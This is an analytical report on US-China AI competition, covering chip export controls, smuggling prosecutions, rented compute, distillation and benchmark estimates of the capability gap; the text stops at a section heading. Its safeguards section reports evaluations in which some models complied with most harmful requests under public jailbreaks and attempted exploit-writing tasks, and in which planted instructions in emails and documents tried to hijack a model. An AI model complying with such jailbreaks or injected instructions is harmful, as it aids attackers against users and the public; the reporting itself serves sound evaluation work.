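# US–China competition in AI: smuggled chips, rented computing power, distillation and the gap at the frontier

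## Background: the developers, the chips and the rules

US companies build the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. These models are programs that take instructions in ordinary language and answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks on a computer. The industry uses the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The gap, or lag, is the time between an American model reaching a measured level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level.

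Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Chinese developers have still stayed fairly close to American ones, and people disagree about how. Some point to smuggled chips, or to computing power rented in third countries. Others suspect that Chinese models were trained on the answers of American ones, or that someone stole American developers' secrets. Chinese developers mostly credit their own engineering. Most of the people making these claims have a stake in the dispute. Nvidia designs the chips and wants to sell them, American developers gain if their rivals run short of them, and officials have past decisions to defend.

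### The developers

In the United States, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Five Chinese developers recur in this report: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, which makes the Qwen models; Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models; and MiniMax, of Shanghai. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.

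Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. American developers mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. If they published the weights, any hosting company could offer the same product for less. The developers would also lose control over misuse, because they couldn't recall copies of the weights or prevent others from training the model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

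Chinese developers mostly publish their models' weights, which makes them open-weight models. Several motives are plausible. These developers entered the market later and were less well known. Publishing the weights lets a foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in Hangzhou run the model on its own machines, and it lets a developer short of chips win users without having to serve them all itself. OpenAI and Google have also published smaller models, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest private. The general difference matters for finding out who copied what, because outsiders can usually examine a Chinese model's files, while for American models they mostly have to rely on the company's statements and the model's answers.

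### How a model is made, and what the chips do

The first stage is pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of words of text, splits them into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's weights slightly so that it gives the correct tokens a higher probability. As a rule of thumb, the computing power (compute) required is about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the adjustment. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in this calculation. A model that uses 100 billion weights on each of 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 6 × 10²⁴.

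US rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the Nvidia H100's TPP as 15,832, which works out to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Chips run well below their peak in real training. At 40% of peak, 2,000 H100s would need about three months for the run above. They would also have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

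Further training makes this text-predictor useful. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then gives the model problems in mathematics, programming or office work, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating these attempts uses much of the compute in this stage.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). In its original form, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which requires access to those probabilities. Outsiders normally get only text from a closed model, so they collect questions and answers and use them as training examples. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial.

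Serving users takes compute too, and memory speed is often the limit. To produce a token, a chip must read the weights that the model uses, which it can do only as fast as its memory delivers them. If those weights fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 6,500 gigabytes a second can read them at most 65 times a second. Each pass produces one more token for every user in the batch. Manufacturers raise this limit with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor.

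Nvidia's chips lead on these measures, and programmers have built years of software around them. In July 2025, after nearly three years of restrictions, most of China's advanced AI data centres still relied on them, according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. The two generations that matter here are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell, which includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research organisation Epoch AI, bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second, so a B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100s. This unit ignores memory. An H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same TPP, but its additional high-bandwidth memory lets it process data faster, as LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips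 to China, Trump says* (2025) explains.

### The chip controls, 2022 to early 2026

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send listed chips, chipmaking tools or related technology to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its chip rules have changed direction more than once, and so have officials' stated reasons for them.

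The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022, when BIS announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chipmaking equipment in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS also claimed authority over certain chips made in foreign factories, which mattered because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. In the release, officials spoke of weapons of mass destruction, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The aim sounded wider at a briefing six days later, where BIS linked the controls to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). A good Chinese chatbot may well be a failure for a policy meant to preserve a lead,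 but not for one meant to keep chips out of weapons programmes.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (17 October 2023) closed that loophole by dropping link speed as a test, and added a limit on "performance density" to prevent future workarounds. For some chips just below the new limits, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether they needed a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery, so that Chinese firms could not buy through foreign subsidiaries. The stated purpose was still military, but the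 changes were also meant to prevent evasion.

Nvidia responded next with the H20, which was weak in arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, so it suited serving models better than pretraining them. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. That is equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s, though this figure understates their value for serving. In December 2024 BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which extended controls to high-bandwidth memory itself, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

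On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of them. The official reason, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors, was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and orders, and later booked a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

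The ban lasted about three months. By mid-July, the government had assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, Fortune (2025) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the H20 was only the company's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Quartz. He also tied the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio (2025). These reasons were commercial and diplomatic, whereas the reason given in April was the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers. Beijing later told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns.

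On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, rated the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials saw the decision as a compromise, because they thought that sending China no American chips would help Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, sell its own.

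Doubts about the whole policy lay behind this. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some in the White House thought the restrictions had more or less failed. The article also cited an opposing view from Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had told a Senate subcommittee that computing resources were almost certainly the largest single American advantage. Allen cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money, only the bans on advanced chips. Liang would have welcomed looser rules, but he would have had little reason to invent this complaint if the chips made no difference.

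The H200 decision became a rule on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial; under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it would judge them case by case, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That line admits the H200 and excludes the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The conditions are elaborate:

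- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory must test the chips on American soil.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips over a network.

Sending the chips through the United States also let the government collect its 25% as an import tax. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a tariff on chips of the same class accompanied the policy change. In the BIS announcement (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In a little over three years, officials had moved from arguing for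 denying China such chips to arguing for supplying them on conditions, and they presented both policies as protecting national security and American leadership. A licence did not guarantee a sale, though, because Beijing was still discouraging purchases of American chips.

### The routes and their legal status

Chinese developers have had several ways to pursue frontier AI capability, some legal and some not. Accusers often treat these as the same, so "stealing American AI" can refer to actual theft, a breach of contract or the legal rental of computing power.

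Smuggling is the plainest breach of US law. It usually works by diversion, which means redirecting chips from a declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a case in which the Justice Department charged one businessman with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and its regulations, and another with conspiring to smuggle goods. The department announced the case on the day Trump cleared the H200, one of the two chip models the network had allegedly shipped. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, and a lively grey market in them has grown up there. US law still covers these sales, because it also regulates transfers within a foreign country, but American agents cannot arrest sellers in China.

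US export controls also affect Chinese-designed chips, mainly by restricting how they are made. The 2022 rules restricted equipment for advanced Chinese chip plants, and foreign foundries need a licence to produce chips for certain companies on the Entity List. In guidance of 13 May 2025, BIS said that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, and warned that using them without authorisation could itself be a violation.

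The law is less clear on remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network without importing them. After 2023 a Chinese company could not buy a controlled chip for a subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could apparently rent time on the same chip in a data centre there that someone else owned. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks.

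When BIS restricted large-scale rentals in November 2026, it also asserted that its 2023 rule had already barred some of them. The National Law Review article mocked the idea, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called the bureau's assertions about past deployments contestable. Law firms have clients in this business, but the record mostly supports their view. In its 2023 release, BIS asked the public for comments on the risks of computing rental, which suggests it did not think the rule had already dealt with them. It later backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which WilmerHale read as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a change in the law. Most earlier rentals are best described as lawful but unintended, as are sales of the H800s and H20s that Nvidia designed to fit under the limits then in force.

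The chip rules do not cover distillation. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to build competing models from their models' outputs, so a developer who does this breaks a contract and risks losing its account or being sued. Using false identities or stolen payment details could also be a crime, though courts have settled few of these questions. Distilling an open-weight model may not breach any contract. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model, for example, expressly allows distillation.

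Stealing a company's source code, or copying model weights from its servers without permission, can be a crime under US trade-secret and computer-misuse law. In January 2025 the Biden administration also brought certain model weights under export controls as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS has since removed the category for weights.

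| Route | What the developer gets | Under US law | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | Chips under the limits of the day (H800, H20), or H200s with a licence | Lawful | Beijing has told companies not to buy the H20 |
| Domestic chips | Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers | No outright ban, but controls restrict tools and foreign foundries, and BIS says that unauthorised use of Huawei's Ascend chips may be a violation | Beijing favours them |
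| Smuggling | Restricted Hopper and Blackwell chips | A crime | Resale is not illegal inside China |
| Remote access | Time on restricted chips abroad | Generally treated as lawful until November 2026, though BIS now disputes part of this; large-scale use has since met licence requirements | The data centre's own contract and local law |
| Distillation | Training examples from a stronger model | No chip rule applies; fraud in obtaining the outputs may be a crime | Breaks the terms of service of the main closed models; some open-weight licences allow it |
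| Theft | Weights, code or trade secrets | A crime | Usually also a breach of employment or confidentiality contracts |
| Own research | Better methods, data and engineering | Lawful | None in particular |

A developer can combine several sources of computing power and training data in one model. It might pretrain on H800s that it bought lawfully in 2023, rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia for the later training stages, and begin those stages with answers from Anthropic's models, collected through accounts that Anthropic did not knowingly provide. Proof that the developer used one of these sources would not show how much that source contributed to the finished model.

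## What tests of the models show about the size of the gap

Evaluators compare models by giving them sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and counting how many each model solves. They express the gap in months by finding how much earlier an American model first did as well as a given Chinese model. Recent estimates mostly fall between three and nine months. Much of that spread comes from which tests evaluators choose and how they count.

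### From scores to months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no natural unit, but for reference, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45. It was released on 18 November 2025, so the gap was 153 days, or about five months.

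This method favours Moonshot, because Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, by 1.6 points, and counting from that date gives a gap of more than eight months. A straight line between the two American scores reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 in late September 2025, which makes the gap just under seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes the same three options and prefers fitted lines, because models are released at intervals and rarely have matching scores.

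The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. If nothing had overtaken Kimi K2.6 by 28 May, its five-month gap would have grown to more than six months. A gap measured on the day of a Chinese release is therefore a low point, and an average over many days will usually be longer.

### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI publishes one estimate of the gap for Chinese models and another for open-weight models. For the Chinese estimate, it took the best Chinese score on each day since 2023 and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no more than one point ahead. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025, when the data end, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

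In the open-weight estimate, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag is only four months. The top open-weight models in that period, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, were Chinese, but the estimate does not show that China nearly halved its lag, because Epoch AI used a different rule. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can pass this test, and noisier scores make the gap look shorter.

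When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. In points, open-weight models were eight behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of seven to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months seems a fairer reading of these data than the headline four.

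An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the open-weight lag at three months and about seven points. That estimate went back to January 2023, so it included a period when American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, were important competitors. The increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that China fell further behind.

Scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60 in the table that ends in December 2025 and 146.46 in the one from May 2026. The frontier usually takes about seven weeks to rise by that much.

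### Public tests, private tests and CAISI

Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability if their questions end up in the training data or the developer deliberately trains the model on similar tasks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. If so, the ECI understates the gap.

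The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It chose its benchmarks in advance, ran the downloaded model on its own rented servers, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

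CAISI's method comes from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

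The individual results are more revealing than the total:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
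| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | not reported | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

V4 Pro is close to the American leaders in mathematics, science and SWE-Bench Verified, and far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's results show that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its model look stronger than it is, but they do not show that DeepSeek trained for the public tests or on their answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, and V4 Pro is just as far behind on the hacking exercises, which are public. Some of the difference must come from difficulty, since a test on which everyone scores above 90% can no longer separate strong models from very strong ones.

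Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged the model's overall level similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, a gap of six months. CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

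According to Aigazine, Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, and the gap grew as the problems got harder.

CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls and has reason to want American models to look good. Choosing the tests in advance limits how much that could affect a score, but not how much it could affect which reports are published. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the department about press reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had not been free to publish its assessments. If the unpublished results differ from the published ones, outsiders can't correct for the difference.

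### Hacking tests

Governments pay particular attention to cyber capability. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get comparable models without the same safeguards.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with a little technical background to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

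Longer tasks were harder for the Chinese models. UK AISI also runs simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test, a result the institute's headline range leaves out. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few. It also thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, since it did not tune its set-up for them.

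CAISI also put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at the level of Opus 4.6. Two institutes found a gap of about four months using partly different tests, which makes the figure more credible, though they also work together.

Their joint study of Moonshot's next large model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was less favorable to China. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, whereas the best models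 did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes call these results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber level is based only on ExploitBench.

Kimi K3 was clearly better than the Chinese model of a month earlier but still far behind the frontier, because the leading American models had improved sharply. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of the largest gains it has ever measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those gains.

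### Safeguards

The evaluators also tested whether models refuse harmful requests, a difference that can't really be measured in months. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* described DeepSeek's models as behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When the testers used publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around refusals, three DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

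GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. None of 31 public attacks that planted instructions in emails, calendars or documents managed to hijack it. CAISI found it more likely to answer sensitive biology questions than American models, but less likely than other Chinese ones. However, GLM-5.2 never refused during ten long exploit-writing tasks where no malicious purpose was stated. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyber tasks either.

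CAISI ran the American models in these tests with the filters that ordinary users encounter, but had the developers' filters switched off for most of the capability tests. The comparison is reasonable, but it covers only prompting. Because others can retrain an open-weight model, even a perfect score on these tests would offer limited protection.

### Has the gap changed since January 2025?

The gap has moved up and down without a clear trend. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not quite caught up with closed models. The analysis also found that open-weight models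 had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

The gap then widened. Eight months after o3 came out, no Chinese model had passed it on the ECI. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model was the best from China so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, from August. In its tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In Epoch AI's later table, Kimi K2.5 was above o3 by the end of January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release.

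In the spring and summer of 2026 the Chinese developers recovered some of this ground. How much depends on the test, even for the same model:

| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, the first above it | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
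| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The figure of 3.4 months comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which applied the same kind of calculation to the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. CAISI's overall estimate of China's lag fell by two months between April and June, but the two figures are hard to compare because they concern different developers and CAISI had meanwhile dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly.

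The evidence that the gap has narrowed is strongest in cyber, where UK AISI made a like-for-like comparison. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relied on data collected by others, also described the gap narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months.

The autumn figures are somewhat worse for China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber as of October 2026. It also puts open-weight models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI and UK AISI use different cyber tests, so the increase from four months to six or seven may reflect a wider gap or just the difference between the tests.

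Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a much larger gap late in 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 and GLM-5.2 had scored 51, so the gap had doubled from nine points to 18. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Newer models alone could hardly explain the four-point fall in the top Chinese score. American models also improved, but readers cannot tell from these scores how much the gap actually grew.

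The article also mentions a nine-month gap, but this is a projection of what might happen if Chinese developers lose access to distillation, not a measurement. For September, it cites Mozilla's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models. Mozilla makes the open-source Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software.

My best estimate from the general tests is that the gap is typically about six or seven months, and shorter just after a strong Chinese release.

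### What a gap in months leaves out

A lag measures how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. Chinese developers may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level. In June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of it.

The tests also miss unreleased models. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, which would make the true gap longer than the measured one. Chinese developers may do the same, so the size of the difference depends on how long each side waits, and outsiders can only guess at that.

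Estimates of the gap also leave out price, which favours the Chinese models. For many companies, a much cheaper model that is half a year behind is a good buy. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

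Good benchmark scores do not guarantee users. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as R1 had at the same age. Scores also don't measure how many users a developer could serve, which depends on its chips. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian complains that American debate mixes the capability gap with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which matter little at the frontier. She writes that benchmarks have consistently put China months behind, while commentators kept announcing that it was catching up.

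Test scores don't show how a developer achieved them. Kimi K2.6 would score 151.60 whether its training had used smuggled chips, rented chips, another model's answers or none of these.

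## What prosecutions and investigations show about smuggled chips and stolen secrets

Under the Trump administration, US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a November 2026 government statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The main defendant in one case has pleaded guilty. The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, but the government has confirmed only that a criminal investigation is under way.

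### The criminal cases

The evidence is firmest in Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025, because Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

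Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, according to his plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China. Lenovo described this as an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity and paperwork, and the court documents don't indicate that the company took part in the smuggling. Some of these chips may not have reached China. The Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

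Two other men in the case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had been charged but not convicted when the department announced it. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers removed Nvidia's labels in US warehouses and relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention that the goods were going to China, and allegedly later discussed a cover story to get detained equipment released. The two men's alleged partners included employees of a Chinese AI company not named in the press release.

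The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies Liaw as a senior vice president and board member and Chang as a sales manager in Taiwan. Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained a fugitive.

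According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered them, and the company had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a figure. Many accounts treat the full $2.5 billion as smuggled, and an FBI official quoted in the press release also spoke of "billions of dollars' worth" sold to buyers in China.

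New restrictions, announced in January 2025 and due to take effect on 13 May, would explain the timing. Fortune (2026) quotes an alleged text from Liaw to an executive at the Southeast Asian company saying that they needed to "speed these up" before then. The volume in those weeks may therefore have been unusually high, so extrapolating it over two years would be a mistake.

Another detail in the indictment suggests the total was well above $510 million. When Supermicro's compliance staff came to check the servers in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of dummies, because the real ones had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared the same trick for a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker getting the dummies ready. If each dummy stood in for a real server, thousands of servers were missing.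 No jury has heard the defence yet, but camera footage and text messages are better evidence than an unexplained gap in the sales records.

The other 2026 cases are similar. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that Matthew Kelly, a New York marketing executive, drafted a pitch in March 2024 to recruit partners who could move Nvidia chips to China, and sent it to his business partner Stanley Yi Zheng over WeChat. In the autumn, police arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips, according to *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Tom's Hardware).

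### Megaspeed and the missing chips

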